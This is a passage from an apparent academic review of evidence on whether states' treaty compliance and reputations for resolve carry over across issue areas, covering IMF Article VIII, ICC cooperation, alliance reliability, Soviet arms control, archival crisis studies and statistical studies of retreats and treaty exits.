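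With only a few pacts per state, such a test could miss even a large trait, so finding no correlation would prove little. In the earlier example of the trade and arms pacts, if each state made one pact of each kind, the correlation between the two breaches would be only about 0.1. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual significance level would require about 700 states, and there are fewer than 200. With ten pacts of each kind per state, the correlation between the breach rates would rise to about 0.54, and 25 states would be enough.

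### Respect for law at home

A government's respect for law at home is the trait most likely to carry over from one issue area to another, since studies of two very different promises point to it.

Simmons studied compliance with Article VIII of the agreement that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which a government undertakes not to restrict payments for current transactions. When an importer's bill or an interest payment falls due, for example, the authorities must make the foreign currency available. Members choose whether to accept the obligation, but they cannot later withdraw from it. Simmons examined which of the countries that had accepted it imposed restrictions anyway between 1982 and 1995, using 691 yearly observations. After allowing for economic pressures such as a weak balance of payments and volatile export and import prices, she found that a country with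 a strong rule of law, at 5.7 on a six-point scale, was 45 percentage points less likely to violate the obligation than an otherwise similar country at 2.3.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why*, studied a promise with no obvious commercial value, the legal duty of International Criminal Court (ICC) members to cooperate with the court. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court, and it threatened to withdraw military aid from some that refused. An ICC member that signed would be going back on that duty.

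In Kelley's statistical model, as Simmons reports it, the combination of a strong rule of law and ICC membership strongly predicted refusal. This suggests that some law-abiding countries refused because they were unwilling to break a promise. If they had refused only because they liked the court, they would have done so whether or not they had joined it. Liking the court also mattered, since many governments that refused emphasised its moral value.

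Kelley also looked closely at four members. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused to sign, mainly citing their earlier legal obligations, while Botswana signed. Three of the four also appear in Simmons's lists of which countries complied with Article VIII, which allows a very small comparison across issue areas. Estonia had a clean monetary record and Botswana did not, so each behaved consistently in the two areas. Costa Rica, however, restricted payments in 17 of the 31 years from 1967 to 1997 but later kept its promise to the court against the wishes of a much stronger state.

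Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Botswana had accepted the monetary obligation only shortly before the data end. Simmons also counted every restriction as a violation without checking whether the IMF had temporarily approved it, so some of Costa Rica's 17 years of restrictions may have been lawful. Still, anyone who used Costa Rica's monetary record to predict whether it would keep its promise to the court would have been wrong.

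It is also unclear how far respect for law extends across issue areas. A political risk firm compiled Simmons's scale to tell investors how safe their money was, so it may measure respect for property better than it measures whether governments keep their promises. Simmons's explanation is that law-governed countries have a valuable reputation among investors and do not want to lose it. That would give a government no reason to keep a promise that investors do not care about. Kelley's result is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that respect for law in one area carries over to others.

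If a government's respect for law carries over from one area to another, a partner can observe that respect directly in the country's courts and in how the government treats their rulings. A breach of an unrelated treaty would then add information only if it revealed something the courts did not.

### Capacity, democracy and neighbours

Administrative capacity is a lasting trait, but it can improve compliance in one area and worsen it in another. Weiss and Jacobson found that countries needed trained staff, money and information to comply with environmental accords. Simmons found that countries with better bureaucracies were more likely to violate the IMF's Article VIII, with the probability rising by 38 percentage points over a two-standard-deviation range of bureaucratic quality. A government needs competent officials to restrict access to foreign currency. A state with a strong civil service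 might therefore keep its environmental promises and break its monetary ones, while a state with a weak one might do the reverse, so that compliance in the two areas would be negatively correlated.

Simmons found that democracy made no difference to compliance with Article VIII after controlling for the rule of law and economic conditions, although many scholars have expected democracies to be more reliable in general. Her earlier work on countries that had joined the IMF by 1980 found that democracies complied less well. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, reports a similar result for alliances, where reliability depends on strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege.

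Violations by neighbouring countries had the largest effect in Simmons's results. Where violations in a region were two standard deviations more common, a country's own probability of violating rose by 62 percentage points. Most of the long-term violators were in Latin America. Simmons could not fully rule out regional economic pressures, but she thinks investors compare similar countries and tolerate a lapse that is widespread among them. If a government restricts payments because its neighbours do, that reveals little about the government itself, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to break a treaty those neighbours are keeping.

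A country's own past conduct was a good guide to its later conduct in the same area, though apparently not because of a habit of keeping promises. Simmons compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not:

| Time since the last restriction | Chance of restrictions, with the commitment | Chance of restrictions, without it |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 69% | 87% |
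| Five years | 3.5% | 5.8% |

After five years, countries that had made no commitment were nearly as dependable as those that had made one. Simmons attributes this to policy inertia, since officials dismantle the system of controls and businesses adjust to doing without it. Dependability that comes from inertia can be very strong and still have no bearing on whether a state complies with arms control agreements.

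### Alliances

Research on alliances supplies the best-known figures for how often states keep their word, and they vary a great deal. Early studies found that states honoured only about a quarter of their alliances when war came. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, went back to what each treaty required. Many applied only to particular enemies or regions, and many did not oblige the parties to fight. Once they took this into account, the rate was much higher. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found a lower rate again, with a sharp difference between earlier and later periods. The most recent estimate is by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

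| Study | Period | Share of tested commitments that states honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence alliances | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About two centuries | About two-thirds |

Much of the decline in alliance reliability after 1945 may result from which cases the researchers could count. In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Storm (2023) finds 59 occasions before 1945 and 43 afterwards when war tested an alliance in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data. Her figures imply that states honoured 36 of the earlier commitments and 6 of the later ones. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but they attribute the low multilateral figure to a few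 closely related cases.

Such a count can mislead, as the American record shows. Under the dataset's rules, the United States failed all five of the tests it faced after 1945. Two of these were in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Another was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. To count as honouring an alliance, a state must join the war with at least 1,000 troops or suffer at least 100 battle deaths, so arms, bases and military help short of that do not count. Yet, as Storm points out, most American bilateral defence treaties commit the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" according to constitutional processes.

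In Simmons's data, the United States never violated Article VIII between 1967 and 1997. Someone who combined the two datasets would conclude that it keeps all its monetary promises and none of its military ones. Downs and Jones were right that a state's compliance rates can differ widely between areas, but some of the difference may come from how researchers define a breach.

In a study that Simmons summarises, Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found that about 34 percent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely if, since the alliance began, a party's relative power or political institutions had changed significantly, or a new outside alliance had formed. A revolution might affect everything the old government signed, including agreements such as fishing treaties that a shift in military power need not affect. A breach that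 follows a change of political system is therefore a better reason to re-examine a state's other agreements than one that follows a change in the military balance.

### Which promises enter the record

All these compliance records leave out the promises that states avoided making. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this point by comparing states to orchestras that choose easier music. The omission could also hide a general tendency to comply or not from anyone who compares states' records across areas.

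Suppose careful governments would comply with demanding treaties 90 percent of the time and careless ones only 40 percent. If the careless governments join only undemanding treaties, and comply with those 90 percent of the time, both groups will have identical records in every area. The difference will appear only when someone pressures a careless government into a treaty it would rather avoid.

Simmons's monetary data contain considerable selection, because the governments that could most easily keep the Article VIII commitment were more likely to have made it. She estimates that a country had only an even chance of accepting Article VIII within 31 years of joining the IMF. Richer countries and countries that traded more accepted sooner, while those using IMF credit accepted at roughly half the rate of others. Her archival research suggests that the IMF tended to advise countries to wait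 if their balance of payments was under pressure.

Simmons controlled for the economic conditions she could measure and found that the commitment still reduced restrictions by about 18 percentage points in the year after a country had lifted them. She acknowledged in a note that she had not corrected for how countries selected themselves into the treaty. Von Stein (2005) reanalysed the same case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and objected that control variables cannot remove selection bias if governments join for reasons researchers do not observe, such as a private determination to liberalise. Using a statistical model that allowed for such reasons, she concluded that the commitment itself had little constraining effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, defending the treaty's constraining power. In her later review, Simmons calls the available methods for handling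 selection "highly imperfect".

Simmons and von Stein disagree about whether treaties change behaviour, but their dispute also affects what a good record predicts. If von Stein is right, governments that kept their payments open did so mostly because it suited them. Their record is then a fair guide to their future monetary policy, but a poor guide to whether they will keep promises made for other reasons. If Simmons is right, some governments kept payments open even when it was inconvenient because they had promised to, and that disposition is more likely to carry over to other issue areas.

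Kelley's case helps separate the effect of commitment from selection because much of the pressure came after governments had joined the court. They had to decide whether to honor a promise that had become harder to keep, and she concludes that commitments constrain states as well as screen them. Some selection remains, because democracies and countries with excellent human rights records were more likely to join.

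Screening also depends on governments expecting consequences, because a government that expects none can sign a treaty without meaning to keep it. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues, whose work Simmons also reviews, examined twentieth-century wars and found that ratifying the treaties that protect civilians did not affect how many civilians a state's forces intentionally killed. The state's military strategy mattered much more.

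In alliances, selection probably makes states look less reliable than they are. Attackers are more likely to choose victims whose allies seem unlikely to fight, while a dependable alliance may deter an attack and so never enter the data. Storm calculates that only 19 percent of the alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were ever tested, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period. A state's monetary record may therefore overstate its compliance and its alliance record understate it, so a researcher would have to correct both before comparing them.

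### The Soviet Union's arms agreements

The Soviet Union kept some major arms agreements and broke others during the same decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compliance is a general trait of a state. It ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

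The Soviet Union largely observed the limits on missile silos and submarines in the nuclear agreements of the 1970s, which American satellites could check by counting. It also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which admitted American inspectors to Soviet missile sites. But it broke its promise on biological weapons by running a secret programme. An American official who relied on the missile record would have wrongly trusted that promise, and one who knew about the programme might have wrongly expected wholesale cheating under the INF Treaty.

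The Krasnoyarsk radar doesn't fit the obvious explanation that Moscow cheated where it didn't expect to be caught. The radar was too large to hide from satellites. American intelligence found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it violated the ABM Treaty. Because Washington had said nothing about the earlier radars, Soviet officials may have expected it to overlook this one too. If so, the likely American response mattered more to them than the risk of detection.

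The two kinds of agreement also offered Moscow different benefits. If it had openly exceeded the missile limits, the United States could have built more missiles in response. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969. As long as the Soviet programme remained secret, Moscow could develop these weapons while the United States held back.

A government with a general willingness to break any promise when it was safe and profitable could have produced much the same record. Its compliance under satellites and inspectors would be no reason to trust its unmonitored promises, even on a closely related subject. A secret breach would be a good reason to distrust its other unmonitored promises but a much weaker reason to expect cheating under inspection. For such a government, how well others can verify two agreements may be a better guide than whether they cover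 the same subject. The Soviet case alone cannot establish this, partly because outsiders could count missiles but could not see into laboratories, and other breaches of unmonitored agreements may never have come to light.

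## What archives show about how leaders judge credibility

Officials may not consult a state's record when they predict what its government will do, whether or not that record is a good guide. Historians can check this because governments keep minutes, memoranda and intelligence assessments, and release many of them decades later. Nearly all the research using these documents concerns threats in military crises, so it examines judgments about resolve rather than reliability.

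### Reading internal deliberations

Public statements are poor evidence of what leaders believe about reputation, because saying that the nation must keep its word helps them win support for a policy that demands sacrifice. When Harry Truman sent American forces to Korea in 1950, he said that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. He may have believed this, but he had a reason to say it even if he didn't. Officials have less reason to misstate their thinking when they privately estimate whether an adversary will fight, since a mistake could lead them into a war.

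Private papers show that American officials cared about their country's reputation. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo in which an official attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. To judge whether the official was right to worry, historians need foreign governments' papers, which can show what those governments inferred from American conduct.

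Researchers usually take a series of crises between the same opponents, find passages where officials on one side predict what the other will do, and note their reasons. If past conduct matters, officials should mention earlier retreats and believe an adversary's threats less after each one. If present circumstances matter, they should talk about forces and stakes, and their belief in the threats should rise and fall with these. Changes in belief are better evidence than stated reasons because they can be traced even when no one wrote down a reason.

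### Press's two sets of crises

The political scientist Daryl Press has used this method to argue that past conduct hardly matters. According to his current calculus theory, leaders believe a threat if the state making it has the power to carry it out and a substantial interest in doing so. He tested the theory on two sets of crises:

| Whose threats, and who judged them | Prediction if past conduct matters | Prediction if present power and interests matter | What Press found |
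|---|---|---|---|
| British and French threats, judged by German leaders in the 1930s | Credibility falls after each concession | Credibility follows the military balance | It followed the balance |
| Soviet threats, judged by American and British leaders, 1958–62 | Credibility falls after each unfulfilled threat | Credibility grows | It grew |

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, studied how Hitler and his generals reasoned during the crises over Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Britain and France had accepted the remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 and the annexation of Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, they let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, which France had promised by treaty to defend. Yet Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats as long as the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them only when it shifted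 towards Germany.

By the Polish crisis of 1939, the two theories no longer gave different predictions, because the Allies had a record of giving way and German leaders also thought them militarily weaker. Press's conclusion about that crisis therefore depends on the reasons German leaders gave, and at least one of these counts against it. According to notes of a speech to his commanders in August 1939, Hitler called his enemies worms and said he had seen them at Munich. In the same speech he listed gaps in British and French armament. He had evidently drawn a lesson from Munich, but the notes do not show how much it affected his decision.

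Leaders had to judge the military balance for themselves, and their estimates could differ. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders thought the balance had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, and that they gave way to gain time for rearmament. If so, German leaders who still feared the Allies in a later crisis judged much the same forces differently. Concessions made to gain time were also weak evidence of what Britain would do once it had rearmed. Britain and France declared war over Poland, so the German leaders who had dismissed their threats were wrong, whether they had reasoned from the military balance or from Munich. Current calculus theory describes how leaders form their expectations and does not claim that those expectations are accurate.

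The Cold War crises are a better test of the two theories. Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, uses American and British archives to study three crises over Berlin and Cuba. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He set another deadline in 1961 and dropped that too. Soviet credibility nevertheless grew in Washington and London, when it should have fallen each time if officials were judging Khrushchev by this record.

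The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, although they did not use past Soviet behaviour to judge Soviet threats. Press concludes that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility, because adversaries will not take it into account.

### Losses in distant places

Other scholars had reached similar conclusions before Press. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf examined what Soviet leaders learned from American conduct in the Third World between 1965 and 1990, including the defeat in Vietnam. He found that they drew no conclusions from it about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Hopf relied largely on what Soviet leaders and experts said and wrote publicly, so his evidence is less direct than Press's.

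Hopf's result counts against the view, common among Cold War deterrence theorists, that a retreat anywhere weakens a state's commitments everywhere. But it does not show that Soviet leaders ignored past conduct. Downs and Jones would have expected the same result, since the United States plainly valued West Germany more than Angola, just as it valued Germany more than Haiti in their example. Separating Hopf's finding from theirs would require cases where the two commitments mattered about equally.

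Myrick and Wang (2026) address the same issue with a recent survey in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*. They found that a weak American response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine lowered Chinese respondents' view of American resolve but did not change their attitudes to Taiwan, including what they wanted their own government to do. Researchers who looked only at policy towards Taiwan would have missed the change in how respondents viewed the United States.

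### Character and circumstances

Jonathan Mercer, on whose work Blandford drew, gives a psychological reason why retreats might not damage a state's reputation among its adversaries. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, published in 1996, studied a series of crises before the First World War. He treats a reputation as a judgement of character that observers use to predict or explain behaviour, so conduct that they put down to circumstances does not create one. His claim that people blame character only for conduct they dislike applies to allies as well as adversaries. Since the two usually want opposite things, they should explain the same act differently:

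| Observer | What the state does | How the observer explains it | Reputation that can form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Stands firm | Character | Resolve |
| Adversary | Backs down | Circumstances | None |
| Ally | Stands firm | Circumstances | None |
| Ally | Backs down | Character | Disloyalty |

Mercer argues that even an ally that blames a retreat on bad character will not always expect another one. He therefore agrees with Press that a state should not fight for its reputation, but for a different reason. He thinks observers do judge a state's character, but give it no credit for acts that suit them.

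Press's two sets of crises cannot show whether he or Mercer is right, because in both sets the observers welcomed their adversary's retreat. Hitler was glad that Britain and France gave way, and the Americans were glad when Khrushchev's deadlines passed. Mercer would also expect the observers to attribute these retreats to circumstances and not think less of the adversary's resolve. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would have to study conduct that the observers disliked.

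A treaty breach is usually conduct of that kind, which is why Blandford expected rivals to hold even an excusable breach against a state. By the same reasoning, partners will tend to attribute years of compliance to convenience. Breaches would then affect their expectations more than compliance, even where a careful observer would weigh the two equally. But Mercer studied crises, and he may be wrong about treaties. Governments are sometimes well placed to know why a partner failed to comply, especially after months of discussing the problem with it.

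Shiping Tang goes further than either of them, arguing that a reputation for resolve cannot form at all because states have no authority above them to protect them. Without that protection, a government cannot safely assume that an adversary is weak or that an ally will be brave, so it plans for the worst regardless of what they did last time. In a 2005 article, Tang calls leaders' preoccupation with their own standing a "cult of reputation". For example, when Cambodian forces seized the American container ship Mayaguez in 1975, just after the fall of South Vietnam, Gerald Ford's administration used force partly to show that the United States was still resolute.

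If adversaries ignore past conduct, experienced leaders in many countries have sacrificed lives and money for reputations that have no effect on adversaries. They could all be mistaken, but sceptics need to explain why the mistake lasts. Tang, unlike the other sceptics, offers an explanation. His claim about worst-case planning is harder to accept. Governments cannot prepare fully against every possible enemy, so they have to judge which threats are more likely, and past conduct is one of the things they could use.

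### Why leaders might not mention the record

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that Press should not contrast past conduct with interests, because past conduct affects credibility mainly by changing what others believe about a state's interests. When a state backs down, observers conclude that it cares little about the issue or that fighting would harm it badly. Later they may say only that the state has no great interest in the matter, without recalling how they learned this. Press would count them as reasoning from interests, although their view of those interests came from the state's record.

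Press accepts that if leaders used an adversary's history to assess its interests or power, that would be evidence for reputation. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that in practice he mostly looked at whether leaders cited earlier crises to justify their predictions. An official's silence about a record is stronger evidence that they ignored it if officials who rely on a record usually mention it. If those officials mention it 80 percent of the time, and officials who ignore it never do, silence is five times as likely from an official who ignores the record as from one who relies on it. At 20 percent, silence is only 1.25 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

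Documents written during a crisis may understate how much an opponent's past conduct matters to leaders. James Fearon pointed out that this conduct is already known when a crisis begins, and leaders have presumably considered it when deciding whether to start one. During the crisis they concentrate on what is new, such as troop movements and the tone of the latest message. The crises that occur are also a biased sample, because a state with a formidable record will be challenged only when something else makes it look weak.

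An invented example shows how much this could hide. Suppose that potential challengers see, on average, a 60 percent chance that a state with a firm record will fight and a 40 percent chance that a state with a weak record will. Local circumstances then change each estimate by -40, -20, 0, +20 or +40 points, with equal probability. A challenger starts a crisis only if its final estimate is 40 percent or less, so the firm state is challenged in two cases out of five and the weak state in three out of five. Among the crises that occur, the average estimates are 30 percent for the firm state and 20 percent for the weak one, a gap of 10 points instead of the original 20. In every crisis involving the firm state, local circumstances pointed to weakness, so the challenger's officials would have good reason to write mostly about those circumstances in their memoranda.

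Argentina's decision to invade the British-governed Falkland Islands in 1982 shows why the period before a crisis matters. Argentina had long claimed the islands. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain had preferred deals to force since the Suez crisis of 1956 and had most recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. He and his colleagues concluded that Britain would not fight for the islands.

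This reasoning came before the invasion. Once the crisis had begun, Argentine representatives repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but they no longer explained why they believed this. A historian who read only the papers from the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force would find a judgement about Britain's interests but no direct evidence that it rested on Britain's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo take the case as support for studying decisions to start disputes, as their statistical work does.

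The Falklands case also shows that a government can predict badly even when it relies on another state's past conduct. Britain sent the task force and retook the islands. Argentina's leaders had drawn on a narrow set of precedents, which left out Britain's fight in Borneo in the 1960s to defend Malaysia, a former colony, against Indonesia. They had some reason to think that colonial disputes were alike, but Britain had faced a resistant white minority government in Rhodesia, not a foreign army invading its territory as in the Falklands. Their reasoning is still consistent with segmented reputations, because they relied on colonial disputes and not on Britain's conduct in NATO or in trade.

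These replies weaken Press's German evidence more than his evidence on Berlin. German leaders chose when to start their crises and could take the Allied record into account beforehand, whereas American and British officials were responding to Soviet demands whose timing they did not choose. If the unfulfilled threats had led these officials to lower their estimate of Soviet interests, even without saying so, they should have found Soviet threats less credible. Instead, Soviet credibility grew. Past conduct may have slowed that growth, but those who argue that reputation matters would need some evidence that it did.

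### How Khrushchev judged two presidents

Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) covers the same Cold War period from the Soviet side, with case studies of how Khrushchev judged Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy. According to Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, Lupton finds that he assessed the two men differently and responded to what each had said and done. She argues that a leader's reputation is easiest to shape early in office, when others know little about the leader, and hard to change afterwards.

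Kennedy feared that the failed Bay of Pigs landing and his poor showing at the Vienna summit, both in the first half of 1961, had made him look irresolute. His fear alone would not show that the adversary saw him that way, since the officials Press studied had similar worries about American reputation. Lupton's evidence matters because it concerns what the adversary thought.

Her findings and Press's may both be right. By 1961 American officials had been dealing with Khrushchev for years and had other ways of estimating what he would do. Kennedy was new, so Khrushchev could learn more from each of his early acts. This resembles Downs and Jones's view that observers infer more from the acts of a new state or regime. If so, a crisis between familiar opponents is a poor place to look for the effects of reputation.

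The reviewers doubt that Lupton can fully separate a leader's conduct from the situation. Brian Blankenship remarks that a leader's statement or retreat has little meaning apart from the situation. Kathleen Powers adds that an enemy may look for evidence that confirms what it already believes. Alexandre Debs, who introduces the reviews, thinks sceptics could still reply that the situation matters most in explaining conflict.

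Later cases also give some support to the view that reputation matters. *Fighting for credibility* examines American coercion of weaker opponents from the Gulf War of 1991 to the Syrian crisis of 2012–13, and finds that reputation played a consistent role. Such conflicts may favour this result. Nobody doubted that the United States could strike Syria, so the Syrian government had to judge whether it was willing to, and past American conduct was obvious evidence. In Berlin, the power of both sides was changing, and officials had to consider more than willingness.

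### What allies want

Leaders often assume that abandoning one ally will alarm the rest. *What Allies Want* (Henry 2020) tests this assumption on the First Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954–55. The Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan held several small islands, chiefly Quemoy and Matsu, that were close to the Communist-controlled mainland and more than 100 miles from Taiwan. When the Communists threatened the islands, American officials feared that giving them up would make the United States look disloyal. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was willing to take military action that might amount to war for a time rather than lose more prestige in the region.

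Henry found that most of America's other allies urged it to make the Nationalists withdraw from the disputed islands. They feared being dragged into a war over places they did not care about more than they feared that the United States would one day abandon them. Concern about disloyalty nevertheless dominated American policy for about seven months. Deterrence theorists would instead expect these allies to want the United States to stand by the Nationalists, and to trust it less if it did not. Mercer also assumes that allies want to see loyalty, though he thinks they give no credit for it.

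Henry concludes that allies look for reliability rather than loyalty. He calls an ally reliable if it agrees with the observer about which interests matter and how to pursue them, even if it doesn't keep every promise. A state may therefore look more reliable to its other allies after it deserts a reckless partner, and it may look dangerous if it supports every partner regardless. Two allies can also draw opposite conclusions from the same act. *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry's later book, extends the case studies to American alliances with South Korea, Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand.

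So allies do learn from how a state treats others, contrary to what the strongest sceptics claim, but they learn about its interests, not its character. This evidence could still fit Mercer's psychological theory. If the allies wanted restraint, he would predict that they attributed it to circumstances, because he thinks people explain welcome conduct that way. Henry's case counts more clearly against Mercer's assumption about what allies want than against his account of how people explain behaviour.

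"Disloyalty" is also too strong a word for this case. The United States had never publicly guaranteed the offshore islands, and it signed a defence treaty with the Nationalists during the crisis. Allies could favour giving up Quemoy without approving of broken treaties. They might have reacted quite differently if the United States had abandoned Taiwan itself after promising to defend it.

### From threats to lasting promises

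In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) review several recent books and see progress towards a consensus that reputation matters, and also a better understanding of when it does. Yarhi-Milo has herself taken part in this debate. The reviewers still find too little work on the psychology of the people who judge reputations, and they complain that researchers focus on reputation for resolve and neglect other kinds.

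Press told The Atlantic that power and interests determine a country's credibility "at least during crises" (quoted in Marquez, *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*), which limits his claim somewhat. In a crisis, officials need to know what an adversary will do within days or weeks, and they can see its forces and consider what it has at stake. A government that signs a treaty has to predict what its partner will do over many years, during which the balance of power and the partner's interests and leaders may change. Present conditions are therefore a weaker guide, and past conduct could matter more, though only if whatever caused it also lasts.

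Keeping a treaty is also different from carrying out a threat. A state that carries out a threat has to accept the losses of a fight, and everyone can see whether it follows through. Keeping an arms agreement means giving up an advantage, perhaps one that the state could take in secret. Khrushchev's missed deadlines in Berlin suggested that he might not want a war badly enough to start one, but they were not direct evidence of whether he would secretly test a bomb after agreeing not to.

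In the autumn of 1962 Soviet officials assured Kennedy that they were sending Cuba only defensive weapons, and on 22 October he told the public that this was false. Less than a year later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American officials may have thought that the lie over Cuba had no bearing on a test ban, or they may have distrusted Soviet promises as much as ever and relied on their ability to detect explosions. To find out, a historian would have to read what they wrote about Soviet compliance while negotiating the treaty, not just the papers on how they judged Soviet threats.

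## How other governments respond after a state backs down or leaves a treaty

Archives show how officials reasoned in a few well-documented crises. Statistical studies cover many more cases and can detect responses that nobody wrote down, though they cannot show why any official acted. One large study counts the military challenges that states face after backing down, and another counts the treaties that governments join alongside a state that has left one. Both measure how other governments treat a state afterwards, so they cannot show whether those governments judged it correctly.

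### Military challenges after a retreat

If sceptics such as Press are right, a state that backs down should face no more challenges afterwards than any other state. In 2015 Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this with a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, which range from threats of force to wars. For each year, they paired potential challengers with potential targets and recorded whether the challenger started a dispute with the target. Who started the dispute matters because leaders who have just backed down sometimes pick a fight to restore their standing, and such a fight would not show that anyone else thought them weak.

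Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave a target a bad record if it had yielded without using force. The record counted in full the following year and then lost a tenth of that full weight each year until it reached zero. They did not count stalemates, compromises or lost wars, because observers could interpret these either way. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but showed considerable resolve by fighting a stronger opponent.

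They found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. This estimate controls for relative power, distance, alliances, democracy and the target's number of recent disputes. Without the control for recent disputes, it was more than two and a half times as likely, because a state with many disputes has more chances both to yield and to attract a challenge. The result held with a second dataset of crises and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years.

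| What the target had done | Compared with | Effect on the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | Not yielding for ten years | More than doubles |
| Yielded last year, leaving out the country it yielded to | Not yielding for ten years | Rises by about 60% |
| Yielded over territory last year | Not yielding over territory for ten years | Territorial challenges more than 15 times as likely |
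| Yielded over something else last year | Not doing so for ten years | Small rise in territorial challenges, not statistically significant |
| Won no war or armed dispute for ten years | Winning one last year | 50% higher |

These are relative figures, and the underlying risks are small. If a particular country would normally start a dispute with a state once in 200 years, doubling the risk raises the rate to once in 100 years. But a state has many potential challengers, so the extra risk adds up across them.

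Countries that had no part in the original dispute also responded to the concession, though less strongly than the country that had won it. This counts against Press, and against Mercer's claim that adversaries attribute a retreat to circumstances. The protection a state gained from a military victory is easier to reconcile with Mercer, who thinks adversaries do credit each other for standing firm.

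An unmeasured weakness could still explain part of the result. A government facing a mutiny might back down one year and be challenged again the next because the mutiny continued, even if nobody paid attention to the first retreat. The controls include a broad measure of national power, but it would miss this kind of trouble.

### Territorial and other disputes

The figures on territory are the closest test of whether yielding on one issue affects expectations about another. States that yielded over territory later faced far more territorial challenges, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on such challenges. The smaller effect had a p-value of 0.067, meaning that if yielding over other matters made no difference, an association at least this strong would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. Narrowly missing the usual 5 percent threshold does not show that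 there is no spillover. The difference in size between the two effects is better evidence that reputations for resolve are partly separate across issues.

Some of the fifteenfold increase may have little to do with reputation. A state can yield over territory only if another state disputes that territory, and states with contested borders will attract more territorial challenges than states without them, whether or not they yielded before. The same claimant may also return for the rest of what it wants. Hidden weakness, such as a mutiny causes, is a less convincing explanation. It would invite challenges after any kind of retreat, so yielding over other matters should have predicted territorial challenges about as well as yielding over territory did.

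Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked for spillover only between two kinds of military dispute, both of which involve a state's willingness to fight. They leave open whether reputations for honesty or reliability spread in the same way.

The effect of a retreat was statistically indistinguishable whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in power. This supports Blandford's view that foreigners rarely change their opinion of a state merely because it has a new government. It is harder to reconcile with Lupton's finding that Khrushchev judged Eisenhower and Kennedy separately. Both could be right if challengers discount a former leader's record but also test new leaders because they know little about them. The two tendencies would then partly cancel out in the totals.

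### Measuring the response to a treaty exit

To learn about reliability, researchers need to study commitments, not threats. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines unilateral exits, in which one state withdraws from a multilateral treaty that still binds the other members. Schmidt takes 2,579 multilateral treaties for 1945 to 2010 from the United Nations' public treaty register. States withdrew from them 1,430 times, but many withdrawals were coordinated, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991. Schmidt classes 572 as unilateral. He concentrates on 222 in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit makes others more likely and governments might change their behaviour in anticipation of them.

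He measures cooperation by counting, for each year, the treaties a country ratifies that the departing state has already ratified. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States already belonged to, so Canada's count towards the United States for that year is four.

A comparison of the years before and after an exit would not be enough, since governments everywhere might have been joining fewer treaties by then. Schmidt therefore compares the change among the treaty's remaining members with the change among countries that never belonged to it. This method is called difference-in-differences. He illustrates it with an invented case in which one state leaves a treaty with two other members, while four states are outside the treaty:

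| Group | Treaties joined per state, before the exit | Treaties joined per state, after the exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining members | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Outsiders | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

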